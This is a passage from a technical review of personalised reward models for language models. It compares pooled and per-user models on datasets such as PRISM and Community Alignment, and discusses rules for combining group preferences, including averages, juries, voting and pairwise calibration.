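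The penalty on large deviations could have suppressed real differences between users, so Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero. They found no benefit from the deviations at any strength. They also found no benefit among the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

On PRISM, the shared direction predicted 63.3% of held-out choices, compared with 59.0% for the existing reward model. A user's own fitted direction predicted that user's choices no better than another user's direction did. On the simulated users, the user's own direction had done better by about 40 points.

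Few-shot adaptation did no better. The researchers trained the shared parts on data from 140 people in Community Alignment, then fitted a deviation for each of 60 new people.

| Pairs from each new person | Shared direction only | With a personal deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
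| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The shared direction adapted the model to the dataset rather than to its individual users. When the researchers fitted a separate direction to each half of the 941 users, the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. But the direction fitted to PRISM was 59.8% accurate on Community Alignment, while the existing reward model was 63.6% accurate on the same split.

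### Planting a preference in the data

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could find personal preferences in PRISM by adding artificial ones. They picked a direction in the feature space, removed any real preference along it, and altered the data so that one group of users preferred answers further along this direction and another group preferred the opposite. With 15 pairs per user, held-out accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial preference to 83% with it. Users' own directions predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for one direction fitted to everyone.

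This shows that 15 pairs per user can be enough to recover a preference, but the planted preference was very strong. Its signal was half as large as the typical difference between two answers' features. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the component of such a difference along a random direction is usually about 1/64 of its length, so the planted signal was about 32 times the usual size. The paper also gives results for a stronger signal, but none for a signal between zero and this one.

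The planted preference also lay along a direction the frozen features already contained. If someone's taste depends on a quality the features don't capture, the method would miss it however many choices that person made. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their tests don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the features represent differently. They used only one base reward model, and PRISM has few pairs per person. Even with simulated users, their method matched only about half to their own true direction.

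### The layout error in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues compared LoRe with their own method using the code that Bose and colleagues had released, and found two errors in that code. The more serious one was that it stored the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a list, which the program then printed with square brackets and quotation marks. The model could recognise a rejected answer from these marks alone, in both the training and test data. All of LoRe's shared reward directions converged on this clue.

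When both answers had the same layout, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly that of the existing reward model. Accuracy of 98% on real people's choices is itself a warning sign, because people probably don't choose that consistently.

The other error was in a penalty meant to keep LoRe's directions close to the existing reward model's scoring weights. The code loaded the model without its last layer and used a column from an unrelated internal matrix in place of those weights.

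According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with the LoRe team indicated that the layout error had affected LoRe's published accuracies. The error was public by December 2025, when Rezk and colleagues called it a known issue and linked to a report on the code's GitHub page. It probably did not affect the two comparisons by other teams described earlier, in which LoRe scored 63.0% and 59.7% on PRISM.

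### SynthesizeMe against a pooled model

Ryan and colleagues report gains for real users with SynthesizeMe, which writes a persona from a user's past choices and adds some of those choices as examples. They tested it on 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM users. Their filters favoured personalisation because they kept only prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for it, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly.

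| Model | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, no user information | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Judge with persona and past choices | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Pooled reward model, fine-tuned | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Same, with persona and past choices | 69.7% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

SynthesizeMe improved the judge's accuracy by 2.4 to 7.9 points. But a pooled reward model fine-tuned on the same two sources beat the personalised judge by 6.5 to 9.5 points without any information about the user. Adding the persona and past choices to that pooled model changed its accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.4 points, within the margins of error. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for judges that haven't been fine-tuned.

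The judge's gain may come only partly from learning about the individual user. A user's past choices also show what people in that dataset tend to prefer, which the fine-tuned model has already learned. Giving the judge another user's persona and choices would separate the two effects.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, the pooled reward model also beat Group Preference Optimization, VPL and PAL by 6 to 13 points on the two datasets. This comparison favours the pooled model because it trained on the full datasets, while the other three trained on the filtered versions.

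### What Personalized RewardBench measures

*Personalized RewardBench*, the April 2026 benchmark described earlier, starts from real people's questions and histories, but nobody chose between its answers. Human annotators instead rated how well each answer met the user's criteria. Answers written to satisfy the criteria scored 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5, and answers written to violate them scored 1.4 to 1.5.

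The violating answers were also somewhat worse in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others. This may help explain why general-purpose reward models do fairly well on the benchmark without any user information. Gemini 3 Flash, the language model that wrote the answers, picked the right one 98% to 99% of the time when it received the true criteria and 72% to 76% of the time without them.

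In the earlier results for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, VPL and Group Preference Optimization beat the pooled model on two of the three topics. The paper labels those runs as having no user profile, so the results may not be evidence for personalisation. All the models were trained on choices from Chatbot Arena. The table shows accuracy on lifestyle questions with and without the profile.

| Model | 3B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, profile |
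|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 71.2% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 65.1% | 67.4% | 66.5% | 66.6% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| SynthesizeMe | 70.1% | 67.6% | 58.3% | 58.7% |

With the 8-billion-parameter base model, VPL led the pooled model by 9.8 points without the profile and 10.3 points with it, so nearly all of its lead seems to come from something other than the profile. However, one passage in the appendix suggests that some models still received part of the user's history in the runs without a profile, so the comparison may not isolate the profile's effect. With the 3-billion-parameter base model, the pooled model was best and VPL was worst. Because the result reversed when the base model changed, it is weak evidence for any particular design.

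### Why the studies disagree

The papers' results on real PRISM choices are more similar than their conclusions suggest. The table compares the pooled model with the best personalised reward model in each study.

| Study | Pooled | Best personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Variational Reward Factorization | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Cai and colleagues, same features | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Ryan and colleagues, 70B | 63.5% | 64.0% |
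| Ryan and colleagues, 8B | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 63.3% | no measurable difference |
| Rezk and colleagues | 64.5% | 62.7% |

The differences range from −1.8 to +1.4 points. The largest gain comes from a paper that proposed the winning method. Rezk and colleagues tested other teams' methods, and every one did worse than the pooled model. However, their reward model had only half a billion parameters, and they had to modify PReF to score single answers.

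Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the baseline. Personalisation looks useful when compared with a model that wasn't trained on the dataset, but much less useful when compared with a pooled model that was. SynthesizeMe reports both results.

The amount of data per person explains less. Personal weights added 7.6 points for the Pick-a-Pic users in Bai and colleagues' study, most of whom supplied more than 60 training pairs. Yet they added nothing in Community Alignment, where the median person had 225 pairs, including those held out for testing. Taste in images may carry over from one prompt to another more than taste in chatbot answers does. The Pick-a-Pic study also used features describing style, colour and mood, on which personal tastes plausibly differ.

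The features may therefore matter more than the number of pairs. Eldagla and colleagues took their features from a pooled reward model, whose training favors features that capture what most people agree on. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, a model with user embeddings reached 68% on TL;DR, against 64% for the pooled model, but it had about 35,000 samples per person. Researchers could test this explanation by training the features and the personal weights together on Community Alignment.

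### Does higher accuracy lead to better answers?

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to answers that people like more. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding, because training a separate chatbot for every user would cost too much. In this method, one language model serves everyone, and each user's reward model steers it as it writes. At each step, the language model proposes several likely next tokens, and the algorithm picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

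$$\ln \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(x, y_{<t}, v).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model's probability for the token, $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far, and $\lambda$ controls how much the reward counts.

The researchers first measured how often this combined score, summed over a whole answer, ranks a user's chosen answer above the rejected one. The table gives results for a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on a version of TL;DR with two opposing preference styles.

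| Reward model | Accuracy of the reward model | Accuracy of the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| None | – | 64.6% |

Only LoRe improved on the language model's own ranking. The other methods may have fallen short partly because the unguided score is an average per token, while the guided score is a sum, which penalises long answers.

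Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to 0 for unrelated ones. The τ between the two kinds of accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, depending on the language model's size. A developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy could easily end up with one that steers the language model badly.

Ranking existing answers is still different from writing new ones, so Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark that tests both using researchers' abstracts and titles. In each pair, the chosen title is the researcher's own and the rejected one comes from a paper with a similar abstract. The language model also writes its own title, which the benchmark compares with the real one. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the two titles on a scale from 0 to 100.

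| Method | Reward model accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by pooled reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Random past choices in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Most relevant past choices in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

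The pooled reward model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles generated with each were about equally close to the real ones. One likely reason is that a reward model can often identify the right title by its topic, which does little to help imitate someone's style. The almost identical scores also suggest that the rewards rarely changed which token the algorithm picked.

Putting eight of the user's past choices in the prompt beat every reward-guided method for language models with 3 billion parameters or more. At 7 billion parameters, prompting with the most relevant past choices beat the best guided method by almost three points. The reward models always had half a billion parameters, so the comparison became more uneven as the language model grew. When the two were the same size, guidance by the pooled model or LoRe did better than prompting with past choices. Rezk and colleagues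 did not test reinforcement learning or picking the best of several complete answers, so their results don't show that personalised reward models would fail in those uses.

They also found that a reward model's scores are a poor measure of how much its own guidance helps. The pooled reward model scored the titles written with its guidance higher than the language model's unguided titles 99.9% of the time, but the guided titles were at most 1.6 points closer to the real ones.

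*Personalized RewardBench* reports that reward models with higher accuracy on its benchmark tend to produce better answers, but the evidence is weak. The paper used six general-purpose reward models both to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small language model. Another model graded the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between these grades and accuracy on the benchmark was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.14 or lower for accuracy on Ryan and colleagues' data. With only six models, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance. The smallest InternLM2 reward model came last on the benchmark but second in both practical tests.

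### Swapping one user's parameters for another's

Personalised reward models can improve the choice of answer without using anything specific to the person. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (September 2026) tested this in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, using explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular user. A language model wrote 64 explanations from a summary of the user, and each method picked one. The researchers used ROUGE-L to compare that choice with an explanation based on the user's own review. ROUGE-L is higher when two texts share a longer sequence of words in the same order.

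The six personalised methods could learn from up to eight of each user's past interactions. Ma and colleagues also trained a small ranking network that takes the user's summary as input but receives no preference pairs from that user.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Preference Optimization | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Small ranking network | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
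| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

When the researchers then gave each user another user's fitted parameters or past examples, every trained method's score changed by at most 0.0008. On Amazon, the gap between the best and worst trained methods was 0.019, more than 20 times as large. The methods therefore differed in how well they recognised a good explanation, and what they had learned about individual users had almost no effect on their scores.

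Ma and colleagues attribute this to the language model having read the user's summary before it wrote the candidates, so all 64 explanations were already personalised when the reward models scored them. Personal parameters might matter more when the candidates come from a model that has no information about the user. They might also matter more with real choices, because this test based its preference pairs on word overlap with the reference explanations instead of asking users which explanation was better.

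## How are the scores combined when one answer must serve everyone?

Some decisions can't be personalised. A forum either removes a comment or leaves it up for every reader, and a chatbot with no information about its users must treat them all alike. Shirali and colleagues add that a developer may choose not to personalise where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

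A conditioned reward model can predict what each group prefers, but not how much each group should count. When training pools everyone's labels, the Borda count determines this by default. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the result won't reflect society's preferences if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors.

### Three groups and three answers

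Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of users. A reward model predicts how much each group would like each of three possible answers, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (10%) | Average by population | Average of groups | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.64** | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.60 | **0.52** | 0.25 |
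| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

Weighting by population picks A, weighting the groups equally picks B, and protecting the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does, picks C.

Equal weighting gives a member of group 3 six times the influence of a member of group 1. Its result also depends on where the developer draws the group boundaries. If the developer splits group 1 into two groups with identical tastes, A's average rises to 0.55 and B's to only 0.54, so A wins.

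The answer a pooled model would pick depends on how consistently people choose, even when their scores for the answers stay the same. If the scores in the table are Bradley–Terry rewards, choices are close to random and the Borda count puts A first, at 0.52 against 0.51 for B. If everyone always picks the answer their group scores higher, B comes first, at 0.65 against 0.60 for A, because 90% of people prefer B to C.

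### What the size of a reward means

The table assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same thing in every group. Preference pairs can't establish this, because adding 0.5 to all of group 3's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged. A would still have the highest population average, since every answer would gain the same amount. But the lowest score for B would become 0.6, so the worst-off rule would pick B instead of C.

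The size of a reward gap is ambiguous too. Let $U(y)$ be how much a person likes answer $y$, and let $\beta$ measure how consistently that person's choices follow their liking. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[U(y_1)-U(y_2)]\big),$$

and the choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in liking. A gap of 2.2 could come from someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly, or from someone who cares half as much and chooses twice as consistently.

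Economists face the same problem when they study choices such as that between a fast train and a cheap one. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that such models identify utility only up to scale, and that researchers usually set the scale by fixing the size of the random error. If a developer fixes it at the same size for everyone, people who choose more consistently appear to care more. For example, doubling group 2's scores would shift the population average from favoring A to favoring B.

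Perfectly consistent choices say nothing about strength of feeling, because a person with a slight preference and a person with an intense one both pick the same answer every time. Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measures the possible damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method delivers. With utilities between 0 and 1 and the same $\beta$ for everyone, the best guarantee for a policy that treats all users alike is

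$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}.$$

The best guaranteed distortion is 1.37 at $\beta=2.2$, where people pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 in 90% of comparisons, and 2.35 at $\beta=4.6$, where they do so in 99%. Yang shows that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no alternative would beat in head-to-head comparisons, approaches this guarantee. Standard RLHF has at least about twice that distortion when $\beta$ is large, and its distortion can be unbounded when the chatbot has to stay close to its original language model.

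Asking people for ratings doesn't guarantee that they use the scale in the same way. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) gives the example of two people rating from 0 to 100, one of whom uses only 0 to 10 and the other only 90 to 100. Standardising each person's ratings may not make them comparable either. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses signals beyond the choice itself to estimate how strong a preference is, but notes that utilities still aren't comparable between domains that no comparison connects. The same problem applies to people, since no preference pair compares how much one person likes an answer with how much another does.

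### Replacing rewards with probabilities

Poddar and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained robots with Variational Preference Learning. Different values of the latent user variable produced rewards on vastly different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for many users. Their remedy replaces an answer's raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other answers $y'$ in the data:

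$$\tilde r(x,y,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z)-r(x,y',z)\big)\big].$$

Every score now lies between 0 and 1. A user whose rewards for two answers are 100 and 50 gets the same scores as one whose rewards are 50 and 0. The worst-off rule therefore no longer depends on the arbitrary constant. This change also improved the robots' performance on the tasks where the researchers applied it.

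The new scores still mix how much a user cares with how consistently they choose. When there are two answers to compare, a user with a reward gap of 2.2 gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Another user who cares equally but chooses less consistently might give them 0.6 and 0.4, and so have a quarter of the first user's influence on an average. The scores also depend on which other answers are in the data.

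These scores also limit how much a strong preference can count. In Shirali and colleagues' earlier example of an answer that one user in ten finds offensive, that user's objection can't push the score below 0, however strong it is. If a developer averages these scores over the population, the result is the Borda count, which ranked the offensive answer first. Personalising a reward model, rescaling it this way and averaging over everyone therefore gives the same ranking as pooled training. The personalised model is still useful for choosing one answer for everyone, because the developer can change the weights in the average or apply a different rule.

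### Naming the people whose judgement counts

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the system's operator choose the weights. The operator specifies people or characteristics to fill a jury of usually twelve seats, such as six women and six men. A model predicts how each juror would rate a new item, and the jury's verdict is the average prediction. Because many people may fit a seat, the system draws 100 juries that match the specification and returns the median verdict.

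The system Gordon and colleagues built is a toxic-comment classifier, not a reward model, but the same procedure works with any model that predicts individual judgements. Their model combines a language model's features of the comment with embeddings for the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups. They trained it on 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280.

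| Information about the annotator | Average error in predicting one person's rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Demographic groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and individual identity | 0.61 |

For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 with no information to 0.65 with the full model. Most of the overall improvement came from knowing the individual, which supports filling seats with modelled people instead of one typical member per group.

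The researchers then asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries for a hypothetical platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high as in the original pool of annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Reversals were more common on comments the annotators disagreed about. This shows that the choice of jury matters in practice, but not that the new decisions were better.

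In the three-group example, the twelve-seat jury that most closely matches the population has seven members from group 1, four from group 2 and one from group 3. It picks A, which averages 0.63 to B's 0.60. Moving one seat from group 1 to group 3 makes B the winner, with 0.575 to A's 0.567. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for a counterfactual jury, one that reverses the decision with the smallest change in membership. This lets outsiders see how much a verdict depends on the operator's choice of jury.

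The case for juries is that someone has to choose the weights openly and can be asked to defend them. But the method doesn't ensure that the choice is fair, and an operator can exclude a relevant group. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms might use a jury to avoid blame for their own policies, and they recommend publishing the jury's composition. The method also needs sensitive information about annotators, which an attacker might be able to recover.

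Jurors can vote by ranking the answers, so their reward scales don't have to be compared. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) does this with low-rank reward models as jurors. In tests with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, both who was on the jury and which voting rule was used could substantially change the outcome. In the three-group example, A wins under any rule that elects an option with a majority of first choices, while the Borda count elects B. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, because language models often produce near-copies of an answer and adding one doesn't change this rule's result. But rankings discard strength of feeling, so group 3's strong dislike of A counts no more than a mild one.

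### Averaging across types of user

Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward. They require a rule to rank the answers the same way under every set of rewards that fits people's choices. Adding a constant to one type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices, so it must not change the ranking. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant, meets this requirement. This rules out Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards, and the worst-off rule, as the shift in group 3's scores illustrated.

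The proof doesn't determine which weights to use. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weight for each person because they think anything else needs a strong justification. The proof also assumes that all types turn reward gaps into choices in the same way, which settles the scale by assumption. It shows that protecting the worst-off takes information that choices don't contain, not that doing so is wrong. A developer could try to supply a common zero by measuring each group's gain over a baseline answer, but then the baseline wins unless some other answer is better for every group.

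An older argument for averaging comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He proved in 1955 that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both follow the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever all individuals are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use this result in *The Sign Estimator* to justify targeting the average.

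Pooled training can favour a compromise over the answer with the highest average reward. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of people judge short, medium and long summaries. One type gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 4, another gives 4, 1 and 0, and the last gives 0, 1 and 0. The short and long summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count, so pooled training can favour it.

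Learning the average instead requires information about who chose. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which a member of every type judges every pair. For one type with reward gap $\Delta_u$, the odds of choosing answer 1 are $e^{\Delta_u}$. Multiplying the odds across types gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose answer 1})}{P(\text{all choose answer 2})}=e^{\sum_u \Delta_u},$$

so the unanimous verdicts alone reveal the sum of the gaps, and hence the average. The method is wasteful. With two equally common types whose gaps are +2.2 and −2.2, only 18% of the verdicts are unanimous. Yet the researchers prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains a chatbot directly on such data and reliably finds the best policy must discard every disagreement.

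The researchers tested the unanimous verdicts on three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The resulting reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a pooled model. To get unanimous labels, they redrew the three types' choices on each pair until all three agreed, so the method used many more judgements than the pooled model. As a more practical method, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the averages to relabel the data for a single chatbot. This uses all the data, but any error in a type's reward model carries over to the average.

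Aouad and colleagues look for a way to learn the average ranking from anonymous choices. They first show why pooled training fails to do this. Under certain assumptions about the data, it computes a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing answer 1. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an undecided person, 0.09 for someone who chooses one way 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. The paper concludes that pooled training ignores the most decided people in the limit, but its formula implies that their influence levels off above zero.

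The sign estimator replaces the usual loss with one that counts only whether the model ranks each pair as the person did, so the model learns to rank each pair as the majority does. If tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority's choice is also the answer with the higher average reward. In tests on simulated people modelled on real ones, the method cut disagreement with the true average ranking from 12% to 8% of pairs.

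The symmetry assumption excludes the case that matters most for minorities. In the paper's example of pooled training failing, 70% of users mildly prefer one answer, with a gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the minority's gap is 3, the average favours the minority's answer, but 53% of choices still go to the majority's. The sign estimator would therefore make the same mistake as the pooled model.

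If the system can observe which groups a user belongs to, it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that adapts to a user's groups, even when those groups overlap. Their method extends the guarantee of Nash learning from the whole population to every group. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single policy would have delivered 1.08 times the utility of their policy and 1.28 times the utility of ordinary Nash learning, which had no group information.

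### Keeping the population's split

Halpern and colleagues train a set of reward functions instead of combining the scores into one reward. The functions have weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, on every pair of answers, the total weight $\hat p$ of the functions that score answer 1 higher equals the share $p$ of people who prefer it. The calibration error is the average of $(\hat p-p)^2$ over the pairs. On a pair that splits people 66 to 34, a single function that scores the majority's choice higher has an error of 0.34², or about 0.12. The error is zero for two functions that rank the answers in opposite orders, if the one that matches the majority has a weight of 0.66 and the other 0.34.

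The method needs several votes on each pair but no information about who cast them. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an average error of $\varepsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one. They train each new reward model on the error left by the earlier ones, then readjust how much weight each model gets.

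On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four such models had a lower error than any single model that always picks one side can achieve. This is a weak test, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 66% share. The set adds several different, internally consistent rankings, each of which a developer can use to train a chatbot.

To get an answer from those chatbots, Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users the range of answers, merging the answers into a consensus, letting each user pick a chatbot, or drawing a chatbot at random according to the weights. In the three-group example, random drawing could return A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The population's average score would be 0.61, below the 0.64 from always choosing A, but group 2's average would rise from 0.3 to 0.44 and group 3's from 0.1 to 0.19. Random drawing seems reasonable for creative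 writing, where variety is welcome, but hard to defend for deciding whether to remove someone's comment.

Matching people's preferences on every pair of answers doesn't guarantee that a small group's favourite can be chosen. Suppose people choose consistently, and 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A set of reward functions can match these shares with 50% of the weight on functions that rank the answers A, B, C, 10% on those that rank them A, C, B, and 40% on those that rank them B, C, A. No function in this set puts C first, so drawing one at random and returning its top answer would never produce C, even if a small group likes it best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise preferences can't determine how people would choose among more than two answers.

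They also prove that a developer can remove outliers, meaning functions that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with only a limited loss of calibration. This protects against extreme views but can also leave a minority unrepresented. Group 3's ranking (C, B, A) disagrees with a random person on 70% of pairs, compared with 30% for group 1's ranking. If the developer removes functions with more than twice the lowest possible disagreement, group 3 loses the only function that represents it.

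### Which designs supply what each rule needs

| Rule | What it needs | Suitable designs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Each group's reward gaps on a common scale, and the weights | Separate, conditioned or multi-head models with group labels; mixtures that assign patterns to users |
| Protecting the worst-off | The same gaps, plus a common zero | The same designs, with rescaled scores |
| Jury | Predictions for individuals, and the traits used to fill seats | User embeddings, a head for each user, low-rank models |
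| Vote by ranking | Each voter's order of the answers | Any design that represents users or groups |
| Pairwise calibration | Several votes per pair, without names | A set of reward models trained on vote shares |

A user-based mixture also estimates how common each pattern is. These estimates can serve as the weights for a population average if the people in the data resemble the population. MiCRo's patterns belong to prompts, not people, so they can't supply a jury or a group average. Low-rank and latent-variable models can add a juror from a few of that person's choices. Freedman uses this to replace old jurors as society's values change.

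No rule can protect a group whose preferences the reward model has failed to learn. Suppose group 3 supplied so few pairs that the model gives it group 1's scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The worst-off rule then picks B because its lowest score appears to be 0.6, although group 3's true score for B is 0.25.
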